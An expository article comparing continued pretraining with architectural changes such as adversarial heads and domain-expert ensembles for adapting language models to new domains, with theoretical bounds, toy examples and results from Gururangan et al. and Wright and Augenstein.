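# Continued pretraining versus architectural change for adapting language models to new domains

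## Domain shift and the two ways of adapting a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them. It is trained on a large body of text and works best on new text that resembles it, but much of the text people want to process is different. A model trained mostly on encyclopedia articles and novels will make more mistakes on clinical notes and product reviews, which have their own vocabularies and conventions. Methods for reducing these mistakes are called domain adaptation.

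There are broadly two ways to adapt a language model to a new domain. The first is to keep the model's design and train it further on unlabelled text from that domain. The second is to change the model, or its training objective, so that what it learns in one domain carries over to another. *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Wright and Augenstein, 2020) suggests that large pretrained models may be better suited to the first approach. This is hard to check, partly because researchers use "domain shift" for several different problems.

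### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Most early work on this question follows a pattern that *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) made standard. BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and its training has two steps. In pretraining, the network predicts words in a large unlabelled corpus, in BERT's case 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. In fine-tuning, a small output layer for the task is added to the pretrained network, and training on labelled examples updates all the parameters. Pretraining takes far more computation than fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues report that the fine-tuning for their results takes an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's accelerator chips.

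The word prediction itself comes in two forms. Next-word prediction, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, give as the usual objective for large language models, minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where *T* is the length of the text and *P* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Masked language modelling hides words anywhere in a passage, and the model predicts them from the context on both sides. BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the positions. It puts a mask symbol in 80% of those, a random word in 10%, and leaves the rest alone, because the mask symbol never turns up in fine-tuning and the model should not come to depend on it. The two objectives are close relatives: *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats next-word prediction as masked modelling with everything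 to the right of the current position hidden.

The 2020 studies in this debate used masked models, which were then the default for classification but are less so now. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) found that next-word training followed by masked training worked better than masked training alone. Both objectives need only raw text, which is the important property for adaptation because anyone with a supply of text can continue pretraining where the original developers stopped.

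### From DVD reviews to book reviews

Suppose a shop fine-tunes a pretrained model on a few thousand DVD reviews labelled positive or negative, then wants to classify its book reviews, for which it has no labels. This has been a standard test case since *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) studied sentiment classification across types of product. Blitzer et al. observed that people express sentiment differently in different domains, and that labelling examples for every domain is impractical. For example, "couldn't put it down" is praise for a book, but a model has few chances to learn the phrase from DVD reviews. The version of their data that Wright and Augenstein used has four product categories (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods), each with 1,000 positive reviews, 1,000 negative reviews and some unlabelled text.

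Books and DVDs may or may not count as separate domains, depending on the definition. The survey *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (Ramponi and Plank, 2020) formally defines a domain as a feature space together with a probability distribution *P(X)* over it, and a task as a set of labels together with *P(Y|X)*, the probability of each label given the text. In domain adaptation, the task stays the same while the source and target distributions differ, *P<sub>S</sub>(X) ≠ P<sub>T</sub>(X)*. Taken literally, this definition makes almost any two corpora different domains. Ramponi and Plank acknowledge that in practice the term is used loosely and may refer to topic, style or genre. In *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016), Plank had earlier proposed treating a domain as a region in a high-dimensional space of language varieties, with some members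 more typical than others.

This looseness has practical consequences. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) pooled 24.75 million Amazon reviews into a single domain. Wright and Augenstein counted books and DVDs as two domains, so the gap they set out to bridge lies entirely within what Gururangan and colleagues called one.

The gap may also be narrow. For *WILDS*, a benchmark of realistic distribution shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews in four product categories and tested it on other categories. They also trained models directly on each new category to separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the category. On clothing, the directly trained model reached 83.0% accuracy and the transferred one 75.2%. On pet supplies, the figures were 78.8% and 76.8%, and in most other categories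 the difference was smaller still or absent. Some of the directly trained models had much less training data, so the true gaps could be larger. Even so, a method that only corrects for the shift cannot gain much more accuracy than the shift takes away, which on product reviews is often a couple of points.

### Three different shifts

Gururangan and colleagues studied the shift from the pretraining corpus to the domain of the task. They started from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT pretrained on over 160 GB of text, and tested it on eight classification tasks in four domains (biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and reviews). Each task had its own labelled training set, with between 515 and about 115,000 examples. In the shop example, this is like having labelled book reviews and worrying only about whether general pretraining has prepared the model for the way people write reviews.

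How far a domain is from the pretraining corpus depends on the measure. Gururangan and colleagues found that, by shared vocabulary, news and reviews were close to RoBERTa's corpus and the two kinds of scientific paper were far from it. But RoBERTa's masked-prediction loss, where lower means a better fit, was 2.10 on reviews, the highest of the four domains, compared with 1.19 on text like its own corpus. This may be partly because reviews are short and give the model little context to predict from.

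Wright and Augenstein studied the shift from a labelled source to an unlabelled target, which is the shop's original problem. Ramponi and Plank call this unsupervised domain adaptation, and reserve "supervised" for cases with at least a few target labels. Wright and Augenstein trained on three product categories and tested on the fourth, repeating this with each category as the target. The model could use the text of the target reviews but never their labels. These unlabelled reviews were the same 2,000 used for testing. Failures in this setting arise during fine-tuning, when the classifier learns cues that work for DVDs but not for books.

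These two problems can occur separately, so evidence that a method fixes one is at best indirect evidence about the other. A model pretrained on all of Amazon but fine-tuned only on labelled DVD reviews has seen plenty of book reviews and may still misclassify them. Conversely, a model pretrained on the open web and fine-tuned on many labelled biomedical abstracts has to process unfamiliar text, but its training labels match the ones it must predict.

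The term "domain shift" also covers the shift from a whole population to its poorly served subgroups. Koh and colleagues write the training data as a mixture of domains, $P^{train} = \sum_d q_d P_d$, where $q_d$ is the weight of domain *d*. In what they call subpopulation shift, every test domain is present in training and only the weights change. The usual goal is to lower the error on the worst-served domain, whereas adaptation to a new target usually aims to lower average error. One of their datasets is for detecting toxic online comments, and some of the demographic groups mentioned in the comments are rare in the training data.

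For the shop, this would be a classifier that does well overall and badly on certain reviewers. Measuring such failures takes care. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, Koh and colleagues found 71.5% accuracy on average and 56.0% for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. Chance variation alone would have put that reviewer at 60.1%, which accounts for most of the gap. Those reviewers were also new to the model, so the test mixes subgroups with unseen domains. More text from a new domain does not obviously help here, since the training set already contains the subgroup's text and other people's text outweighs it.

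### What each strategy does and what it needs

Ramponi and Plank sort adaptation methods into data-centric, model-centric and hybrid ones. Continued pretraining is data-centric and leaves the architecture unchanged. The shop would continue training the pretrained model on the same word-prediction objective, using unlabelled book reviews, and only then fine-tune it on its labelled DVD reviews. Gururangan and colleagues named two versions. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) makes roughly one pass over a large corpus from the domain, between 2.1 and 8.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in their four cases. Task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT) makes 100 passes over the unlabelled text of the task's own training set. DAPT takes far more compute, but a lab runs it only once per domain and can reuse the model for every task there. According to Chen and colleagues, the main danger is forgetting,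 in which the model loses general abilities as training on the new text overwrites them.

Continued pretraining is still used for much larger models, and it can change their weights only slightly. *Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) examined the weight matrices of large language models before and after continued pretraining on domains such as mathematics and code. The singular values, which give the strength of each direction in a matrix, hardly changed, and most of the adaptation came from changes in the directions. The researchers could undo up to 60% of the updates to attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, with no measurable loss of quality.

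Architectural change covers two rather different devices in Wright and Augenstein's study. The adversarial head is a small classifier that tries to tell, from the encoder's internal representation of a review, which domain the review came from. During training the head learns to get this right, while the encoder receives the head's gradient with its sign reversed and so moves towards representations that make the domains hard to tell apart. The hope is that book reviews end up among the DVD reviews in that space, where a sentiment rule from DVDs will apply to them. Domain-expert classifiers take the opposite approach to differences between domains and preserve them. Each labelled source domain gets its own copy of the pretrained model, a further copy trains on all sources together, and some rule combines the predictions. The simplest rule averages them:

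$$p(x) = \frac{1}{K+1}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x) + p_g(x)\right)$$

where the $p_k$ come from the *K* experts and $p_g$ from the shared copy. More elaborate rules learn a separate weight for each expert on each review.

The two methods use quite different resources. The table's figures for continued pretraining come from Gururangan and colleagues, and its figures for architectural change come from Wright and Augenstein's sentiment experiments with three labelled sources.

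| Method | Unlabelled text | Labels | Extra compute | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPT | A large domain corpus, 11 to 48 GB | Task labels | 12,500 pretraining steps, once per domain | None |
| TAPT | The task's own text, as little as 80 KB | Task labels | About 200 steps in the smallest case | None |
| Adversarial head | Target text | Task labels from the source, plus the domain of each text | About 10 minutes on top of a 45-minute run | About 3,000 on a base of 67 million |
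| Domain-expert classifiers | None | Task labels from several source domains | Total run of 1 h 40 min to 3 h 25 min, against 45 minutes | Four times the base model in total |

Wright and Augenstein ran their jobs on a shared cluster, so the run times are approximate. On their other task, detecting rumours in tweets, the adversarial head increased the run time from 24 minutes to about an hour.

A shop with labels only for DVDs could not build a set of domain experts, because that requires labels from several domains. It could use an adversarial head or continued pretraining once it had collected some unlabeled book reviews. The term "architectural" fits the adversarial head only loosely, because the head is used during training and not for the final predictions. Ramponi and Plank classify it as a change to the loss function. In recent work on large models, the term more often refers to new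 modules inside the network. Chen and colleagues describe methods that add parameters for each new task and keep the original weights frozen, which limits forgetting but weakens transfer between tasks.

### "A better prior" and "a better posterior"

Later discussion of the two strategies follows the contrast that Wright and Augenstein drew in the closing paragraph of their paper. They wrote that large pretrained transformers may be better suited to data-driven techniques such as that of Gururangan and colleagues, which focus on "inducing a better prior into the model through pretraining", than to techniques that focus on "learning a better posterior with architectural enhancements".

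In Bayesian terms, a prior is a belief held before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is that belief updated with the evidence. Here the pretrained parameters correspond to the prior and the labelled reviews to the evidence. Continued pretraining on book reviews changes the parameters before any training on labels, while adversarial heads and domain experts are used during that training. But Wright and Augenstein offered no derivation and defined neither term. Earlier in the same paper, they used "posteriors" for the output probabilities of classifiers trained on single domains. In that sense, a better posterior is a better estimate of how likely a review is to be positive, which continued pretraining also aims to produce. The phrase is most useful as a statement about which stage of training to intervene in.

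It was also only a suggestion, because the study did not test continued pretraining. Wright and Augenstein tested ten variants of DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and fine-tuned all ten directly from the published parameters. In their experiments on architectural change, adversarial training had mixed effects and plain averaging was the best way to combine experts. For continued pretraining, they relied on other people's work. Gururangan and colleagues had reported gains from it, but with a larger model and with labels from the target domain. A 2019 study by Han and Eisenstein, which Wright and Augenstein also cited, was closer to the shop's problem. It found that further masked language modelling helped a model transfer from a labelled source domain to a new target domain, though the task was labelling individual words.

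This was a reasonable guess on the evidence of 2020, and "may be better suited" was suitably cautious. Wright (2022) summarised the study in the opening chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, describing the experts and the adversarial training but leaving out the comparison with pretraining. A direct test would start both strategies from the same model, with the same labelled DVD reviews and the same unlabelled book reviews. The two 2020 papers don't allow such a comparison, partly because the adversarial heads used 2,000 unlabelled target reviews, while DAPT on reviews used nearly 25 million.

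## What theory predicts for each strategy

Wright's thesis repeats the contrast between a better prior and a better posterior almost word for word. The claim about priors can be stated exactly, in a form that shows when continued pretraining should help and when its effect should fade. The claim about posteriors fits adversarial heads and domain experts only loosely, and older theory on learning from one domain and predicting in another is more useful for them.

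### Fine-tuning with an explicit prior

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, fine-tuned image classifiers by minimising

$$\tilde J(w,v) = J(w,v) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w - w^0\rVert^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2$$

where *J* is the usual loss on the labelled examples, *w* stands for the weights that come from pretraining, *w*<sup>0</sup> for their pretrained values, and *v* for the weights of the new output layer. The middle term is a penalty for leaving the pretrained weights. Since *J* is the negative log-probability of the labels, minimising the whole sum gives the most probable weights under Bayes' rule, provided that the prior on *w* is a bell curve centred on *w*<sup>0</sup> with precision *α*. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high value means a confident prior.

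Continued pretraining replaces *w*<sup>0</sup> with values learned partly from the new domain's text and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. "A better prior" then means one centred closer to weights that work in the target domain. The output layer does not benefit directly, because its prior is still centred on zero.

A model with a single weight is enough to show the effect. Suppose the ideal weight for book reviews is 1, the prior has precision 10, and each labelled review acts as a measurement of the weight with precision 1. The most probable weight is an average of the prior centre *m* and the label mean $\bar y$, weighted by precision:

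$$\hat w = \frac{10\,m + n\,\bar y}{10+n}$$

where *n* is the number of labels. Let general pretraining give *m* = 0 and continued pretraining on book reviews give *m* = 0.8. The table shows the resulting weight, first with book labels that average exactly 1, then with DVD labels that average 0.4 because the best weight for DVD reviews is different.

| Labels | Label mean | Weight from centre 0 | Weight from centre 0.8 |
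|---|---|---|---|
| 10 book reviews | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 book reviews | 1 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| 10 DVD reviews | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 DVD reviews | 0.4 | 0.396 | 0.404 |

With ten book labels, the better centre makes a large difference. With a thousand it hardly matters, because the labels supply nearly all the information. DVD labels, which come from the source domain, move the model away from a good prior, and more of them move it further. Starting from 0.8, the model is 0.2 away from the ideal weight with no labels, 0.4 away after ten DVD labels and about 0.6 away after a thousand.

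The example exaggerates the danger because its single weight cannot hold both the DVD value and the book value. A network with millions of weights may keep much of what it learned about book reviews in weights that training on the DVD labels barely changes. The network also needs some labels, because word prediction alone does not determine which output should mean "positive".

Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. Li and colleagues point out that only the starting point and early stopping tie the result to the pretrained model, and that the usual weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) argue in *Pre-Train Your Loss* that a good optimiser should reach the same solution from any starting point, except where several solutions have identical training loss. In the one-weight model, fine-tuning to completion without the penalty always gives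 the mean of the labels.

Early stopping restores some of the prior's influence. If each training step closes a tenth of the gap to a label mean of 1, seven steps take the weight from 0 to 0.52, or from 0.8 to 0.90, which is close to what the prior gave with ten labels. After fifty steps, the weights are 0.995 and 0.999. Shortening fine-tuning therefore has a similar effect to making the prior more confident. Large networks have many solutions with the same training loss, so their starting point can matter even after training has converged.

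A prior's width matters as well as its centre. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues built a prior by fitting a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of a pretrained image model, making it wider in directions where changing the weights raised the pretraining loss only a little. On an image classification task, this prior did consistently better than one with the same centre but equal width in every direction. They also had to widen it before use, because more pretraining data narrows the distribution without making the best weights for the new task equally certain. Making the prior too narrow hurt performance much more than making it too wide.

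A badly placed prior can be worse than none. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that penalising distance from the pretrained weights did worse than ordinary weight decay when the target images were unlike the pretraining images. That penalty's earlier successes had come on targets very similar to the pretraining data. By the same reasoning, continued pretraining on the wrong domain could leave a model worse off than general pretraining.

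### Where "posterior" fits loosely

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues widen the posterior from pretraining and then, as is normal in Bayesian updating, use it as the prior for fine-tuning. Given the same labels, a prior centred nearer the truth will usually produce a posterior nearer the truth too.

Adversarial training changes the objective so that the encoder minimises $L_{\text{task}} - \mu L_{\text{domain}}$, where $L_{\text{domain}}$ is the loss of the best domain classifier the head can find and $\mu$ sets the strength of the term. A Bayesian update raises the probability of weights that predict the evidence well, but the minus sign here favours encoder weights that make the domain labels hard to predict. This preference for certain features does not come from the task labels, so it arguably resembles a prior more than a posterior.

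Domain-expert classifiers change the family of models, because an average of four networks can compute functions that one network of the same size cannot. Bayesian model averaging also averages predictions, but it counts each set of parameters in proportion to its probability given all the data, while experts trained on different products get equal votes. Some expert language models do compute a posterior, but over which domain a text belongs to. The 2020 wording therefore gives a reasonable account of what continued pretraining might do, but no reason to expect it to beat the alternatives.

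### A bound on target error

Theory that covers the shop's problem directly comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They proved that every classifier *h* in a family *H* satisfies

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T) + \lambda$$

The left-hand side is the error rate in the target domain. The source error $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the error rate on DVD reviews, which the shop can estimate from its labels.

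The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree on source text and how often they disagree on target text. Suppose two sentiment classifiers agree on every DVD review but disagree on half of the book reviews. The divergence is then at least 1, and no number of labelled DVD reviews can show which classifier is right about books. Estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled text.

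The joint error *λ* is the lowest total of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can reach. If no single classifier works well for both products, *λ* is large and the bound guarantees little, however well the shop's classifier does on DVDs. Measuring *λ* requires target labels, which the shop doesn't have.

The proof compares *h* with *h*\*, the classifier with the lowest total error on source and target text. On target text, the error rate of *h* is at most the error rate of *h*\* plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on target text exceeds their disagreement rate on source text by at most half the divergence. On source text, their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

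The bound is not much use as a numerical guarantee, because the full theorem adds a term for estimating the divergence from a finite sample, and this term can be large. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on Amazon reviews, using linear classifiers over 1,600 frequent words and word pairs, with at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product. With 5,000 per product, the sampling term is nearly 10, though an error rate cannot exceed 1. They instead used the theory qualitatively. With clothing reviews as the target, more distant source products led to higher error, as the theory predicts. They also judged *λ* negligible for sentiment, since words that praise one product tend to praise others too.

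The same theory implies that source labels have limited value. If some target labels are available, training can weight the two sets differently, and the best weighting depends on the distance between the domains and the complexity of the classifier. With values close to those of the review data, once there are about 3,130 target labels, the error bound is lowest when training ignores the source labels entirely, even if their supply is infinite. Beyond that point, the bias they introduce outweighs the information they add.

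For several sources, Ben-David and colleagues derived a bound that depends on the distance between the target and a weighted mixture of the sources. Uneven weights help if they make the mixture resemble the target, but they waste data. With three equal-sized sources, putting all the weight on one multiplies the bound's sampling term by √3, or about 1.7. The result applies to one classifier trained on weighted data, so it carries over to separately trained experts only by analogy. It still suggests why plain averaging was hard to beat in Wright and Augenstein's experiments, where no product category was an obvious match for the others.

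### Measuring the distance between domains

Researchers usually replace the divergence with something easier to compute, the proxy A-distance. They train a classifier to tell source text from target text, measure its error rate *e* on equal amounts of each, and calculate

$$\hat d_A = 2(1-2e)$$

A classifier that guesses has *e* = 0.5 and gives a distance of 0. An error of 0.25 gives 1, an error of 0.05 gives 1.8, and perfect separation gives the maximum of 2.

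An early experiment showed that a small distance is not enough for good transfer. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues adapted a part-of-speech tagger from financial news to biomedical abstracts using three representations of the text. The first was the original set of 3 million features. The second compressed these at random to 200 dimensions. The third, structural correspondence learning, also had 200 dimensions but built them from how features co-occur with words common in both domains.

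| Representation | Training loss on source | Proxy A-distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random compression | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The two compressed representations give almost the same distance between domains, but the random one has more than twice the error of the other. Random compression made the domains look alike by discarding most of what the tagger needed. The bound accounts for this because it includes the source error, which rises here as the divergence falls.

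A trained domain classifier gives only a lower bound on the divergence, but the theorem needs an upper bound. A proxy distance of 0 shows that one classifier failed to separate the domains, and a better one might succeed. *UDALM* (Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2021) found no correlation between proxy A-distance and target performance with BERT.

### Why invariant features can fail

Adversarial training aims to lower the divergence while keeping the source error low. This would be a sound strategy if the joint error *λ* were fixed, but *λ* also depends on the features. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes the resulting trade-off. The divergence is a maximum over the classifiers that the features allow, and *λ* is a minimum over the same classifiers. Features that discard information leave fewer distinct classifiers, which tends to reduce the divergence and raise *λ*. The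 adversarial objective does not account for this increase, because measuring it would require target labels.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed an extreme case in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Source examples are spread evenly between −1 and 0 on a number line and are positive above −½. Target examples are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1½. A classifier that answers "positive" between −½ and 1½ makes no errors in either domain. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 makes the features perfectly invariant, because both domains then fill the interval from 0 to 1. But the source positives now occupy the upper half and the target positives the lower half, so any answer a classifier gives at a point is right in one domain and wrong in the other. The two error rates therefore always sum to 1, so a perfect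 source classifier gets every target example wrong.

In that construction, half the examples in each domain are positive, so the failure comes entirely from matching the wrong groups. Unequal class proportions also cause errors. Suppose 50% of DVD reviews and 90% of book reviews are positive. A classifier that is perfect on DVD reviews labels half of them positive. If the features are perfectly invariant, it must also label half of the book reviews positive, so it mislabels at least 40% of all book reviews.

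Even if we accept some mistakes on DVDs, the error rates on DVDs and books must sum to at least 0.4, because a classifier that calls a share *q* of each domain positive has an error of at least |0.5 − *q*| on DVDs and at least |0.9 − *q*| on books. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that, in general, the two errors sum to at least the difference in the proportion of positives. The paper studies fairness between groups of people, with a group in the place of a domain. Approximate invariance lowers the limit. If the predicted shares can differ by 10 percentage points, the errors in this example must still sum to at least 0.3.

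Zhao and colleagues' weaker inequality for domain adaptation gives a floor of only about 0.07 for these proportions. They also tested for the effect by training adversarial models to transfer between three sets of handwritten or photographed digits with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly within the first ten iterations, then slowly fell while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ.

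Also matching the domains within each class, so that positive DVD reviews line up with positive book reviews, does not fix this. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), another paper on fairness, rules out having both kinds of invariance at once. With the same proportions as before, let *a* be the distribution of features for positive reviews and *b* the distribution for negative ones, each the same in both domains. For the domains to match overall as well, 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* must equal 0.9*a* + 0.1*b*, which forces *a* = *b*. The features then contain no information about sentiment. Matching within classes alone is still possible, but it requires a way to guess the target labels.

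These results limit what invariance can achieve, but they don't show that adversarial training must do harm. In practice, training only partly matches the feature distributions across domains, and the adversarial head's weight in the loss is often small. When classes are balanced, as in the Amazon data that Wright and Augenstein used, the lower bound on error from differing class proportions is zero.

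### Transfer without invariance

*Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) shows how pretraining can transfer between domains even without domain-invariant features. If transfer required invariance, continued pretraining would look like a poor strategy, because word prediction does not train a model to hide the domain. The paper studies contrastive pretraining on images, which trains an encoder to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar features to unrelated images. The alterations include colour changes and crops that keep as little as 8% of the picture.

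Their simplest example has labelled sketches of clocks and butterflies, and the task is to classify photographs of them. A tight crop of a clock sketch might pass for part of a butterfly sketch, and a clock photograph drained of colour might pass for a clock sketch. The analysis treats the four kinds of image as points in a network, with links whose strength reflects how often alteration makes two kinds overlap:

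- *ρ* links images with the same class and the same style
- *α* links the same class across styles
- *β* links different classes within a style
- *γ* links images that differ in both

Shen and colleagues assume that *ρ* is the largest and *γ* the smallest. Turning a clock photograph into something like a butterfly sketch requires changing both the object and the medium, so it should be rare.

Contrastive pretraining then amounts to finding the strongest patterns in this network. Apart from a constant, there are three. The style pattern separates sketches from photographs and has strength *ρ* + *β* − *α* − *γ*. The class pattern separates clocks from butterflies and has strength *ρ* + *α* − *β* − *γ*. The mixed pattern groups clock sketches with butterfly photographs and has strength *ρ* + *γ* − *α* − *β*. If *ρ* = 10, *α* = *β* = 3 and *γ* = 1, the style and class patterns both have strength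 9 and the mixed pattern has strength 5. An encoder with room for the constant and two more features therefore keeps style and class. A classifier trained on sketches uses only the class feature, so it transfers perfectly to photographs even though the features reveal every image's style.

The outcome depends on this condition. If *α* is reduced to 0.5, clocks in one style rarely resemble clocks in the other, and the value for the class pattern falls to 6.5 while the value for the mixed pattern rises to 7.5. The encoder then keeps the mixed pattern, and a classifier trained on sketches gets every photograph wrong.

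Shen and colleagues extended the argument to many classes and to random networks. In these networks, the target error shrinks as the number of examples grows, and a simple classifier can still identify the domain. They also constructed a case in which pretraining reaches zero target error, while some optimal solutions to the adversarial objective misclassify a third of the target examples. This case proves that such solutions exist but doesn't establish how often real training reaches them.

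Their experiments used four image benchmarks and gave both methods the same alterations. Pretraining beat adversarial training by about 4, 5 and 20 percentage points on three benchmarks and trailed by 1 point on the fourth, DomainNet. The 20-point gap involved a public model pretrained on images from the target dataset. On DomainNet, a classifier could identify the domain with 8% error from the pretrained features and 14% from the adversarial ones. The formula above converts these errors to proxy distances of about 1.7 and 1.45. The adversarial features were therefore also far from invariant, so the experiment compares features that separate the domains to different degrees.

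Shen and colleagues found more direct support when they removed from the pretraining data the images that were hardest to assign to a domain, which are the most likely to link the domains. Target accuracy fell by 4 to 16 points compared with pretraining on random subsets of equal size. They also estimated the link strengths for 12 pairs of domains. Using these estimates, a formula with two fitted parameters explained 78% of the variation in the pretrained models' target accuracy, though 12 pairs are few for such a fit.

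Applying this to text takes some guesswork, because these encoders were trained contrastively on source and target images together, whereas continued pretraining with masked word prediction starts from a general model and often uses only target text. But masking words could link domains in a similar way. With the product name masked, "I bought this ___ for my sister and she loved it" could come from a review of a book, a DVD or a toaster, and what the model learns from one would apply to the others.

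### Predictions that experiments can check

If the task labels come from the target domain, continued pretraining should help more when there are fewer labels and when general pretraining is a poor fit for the text. Pretraining on an irrelevant domain should hurt performance.

When the labels come only from a source domain, long fine-tuning on many of them should erode the gain from continued pretraining. Continuing word prediction on target text during fine-tuning should protect that gain, because the model then keeps learning from the target text as well as the source labels.

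Adversarial heads should lower the proxy A-distance without reliably raising target accuracy, and they should do worst where class proportions differ between domains. If they also fail on balanced sentiment data, something else must be the cause, perhaps mismatched classes or a higher source error. In the rumour data that Wright and Augenstein used, about a third of the tweets are rumours. If that share varies between news events, even a perfectly invariant model must make some errors. Learned weights for domain experts should beat a plain average only when some sources are clearly closer to the target than others.

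The two accounts of transfer differ most clearly in what they predict about domain information. If invariance drives transfer, target accuracy should rise as the domains become harder to tell apart, as measured by a falling proxy A-distance. If the account of Shen and colleagues holds for text, continued pretraining can raise target accuracy even while the domains stay easy to tell apart, and transfer should get worse if passages that could belong to either domain are removed from the pretraining text.

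## Experiments on continued pretraining alone

Most evidence for continued pretraining comes from experiments that compare a model with and without extra training on unlabelled text, but don't test rival methods. These experiments can still test three of the predictions above, those about the number of labels, the fit of general pretraining and irrelevant text. Gururangan and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2020. Other researchers have since rerun parts of it and found smaller gains.

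### Four domains and eight tasks

Gururangan and colleagues applied DAPT to RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of the model, separately for each of four domains, with 12,500 steps per domain. For TAPT, they trained on each task's own text for 100 passes, hiding different words each time. They also tried DAPT followed by TAPT. They then fine-tuned every model on the task's labeled examples in the same way, five times with different random seeds, which fix chance details such as the order of the training examples.

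Each domain had two classification tasks:

- In biomedicine, ChemProt asks how a chemical and a protein are related, and RCT asks which part of an abstract a sentence belongs to.
- In computer science, ACL-ARC asks why one paper cites another, and SciERC asks how two scientific terms are related.
- In news, HyperPartisan asks whether an article is extremely partisan, and AGNews asks for its topic.
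- In reviews, Helpfulness asks whether readers found an Amazon review useful, and IMDB asks whether a film review is positive.

DAPT gives the model more training as well as more relevant text. To control for the extra training, Gururangan and colleagues also fine-tuned models adapted to the wrong domain: the reviews model for the biomedical tasks, the news model for computer science, the computer science model for news, and the biomedical model for reviews.

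The table gives test scores as F1, which combines recall (the share of a class's examples that the model finds) and precision (the share of its predictions for that class that are right). The figure after each ± is the standard deviation over the five seeds.

| Task | Training labels | RoBERTa | Wrong domain | DAPT | TAPT | DAPT then TAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | 4,169 | 81.9 ± 1.0 | 79.4 ± 1.3 | 84.2 ± 0.2 | 82.6 ± 0.4 | 84.4 ± 0.4 |
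| RCT | about 180,000 | 87.2 ± 0.1 | 86.9 ± 0.1 | 87.6 ± 0.1 | 87.7 ± 0.1 | 87.8 ± 0.1 |
| ACL-ARC | 1,688 | 63.0 ± 5.8 | 66.4 ± 4.1 | 75.4 ± 2.5 | 67.4 ± 1.8 | 75.6 ± 3.8 |
| SciERC | 3,219 | 77.3 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 0.9 | 80.8 ± 1.5 | 79.3 ± 1.5 | 81.3 ± 1.8 |
| HyperPartisan | 515 | 86.6 ± 0.9 | 76.4 ± 4.9 | 88.2 ± 5.9 | 90.4 ± 5.2 | 90.0 ± 6.6 |
| AGNews | 115,000 | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.5 ± 0.2 | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 94.5 ± 0.1 | 94.6 ± 0.1 |
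| Helpfulness | 115,251 | 65.1 ± 3.4 | 65.1 ± 2.8 | 66.5 ± 1.4 | 68.5 ± 1.9 | 68.7 ± 1.8 |
| IMDB | 20,000 | 95.0 ± 0.2 | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 95.4 ± 0.2 | 95.5 ± 0.1 | 95.6 ± 0.1 |

The paper's table gives 18,040 training sentences for RCT, while its text gives 180K. The larger number is right, and the table is almost certainly missing a digit. *PubMed 200k RCT* (Dernoncourt and Lee, 2017), the source of the dataset, lists 15,000 training abstracts containing 180,000 sentences. The models Gururangan and colleagues released for this task also have "180K" in their names.

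Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) followed by task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT) gave the best average score on seven of the eight tasks. TAPT alone beat DAPT alone on five, though it uses far less text.

### How large the gain is

DAPT raised the test score on seven of the eight tasks and left AGNews unchanged. The mean gain was 2.75 points and the median was 1.5. ACL-ARC accounted for 12.4 of the 22 points gained in total, and the other seven tasks, including AGNews, gained an average of 1.4.

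ACL-ARC is a weak basis for such a large share of the result. It has only 139 test items in six classes, and its score weights each class's F1 equally, so a few citations in a rare class can move it by several points. HyperPartisan has 65 test articles, so one article changes accuracy by about 1.5 points, which is roughly the size of DAPT's gain there. Gururangan and colleagues also replaced HyperPartisan runs in which fine-tuning had failed, so the average excludes some of the failures a user would encounter.

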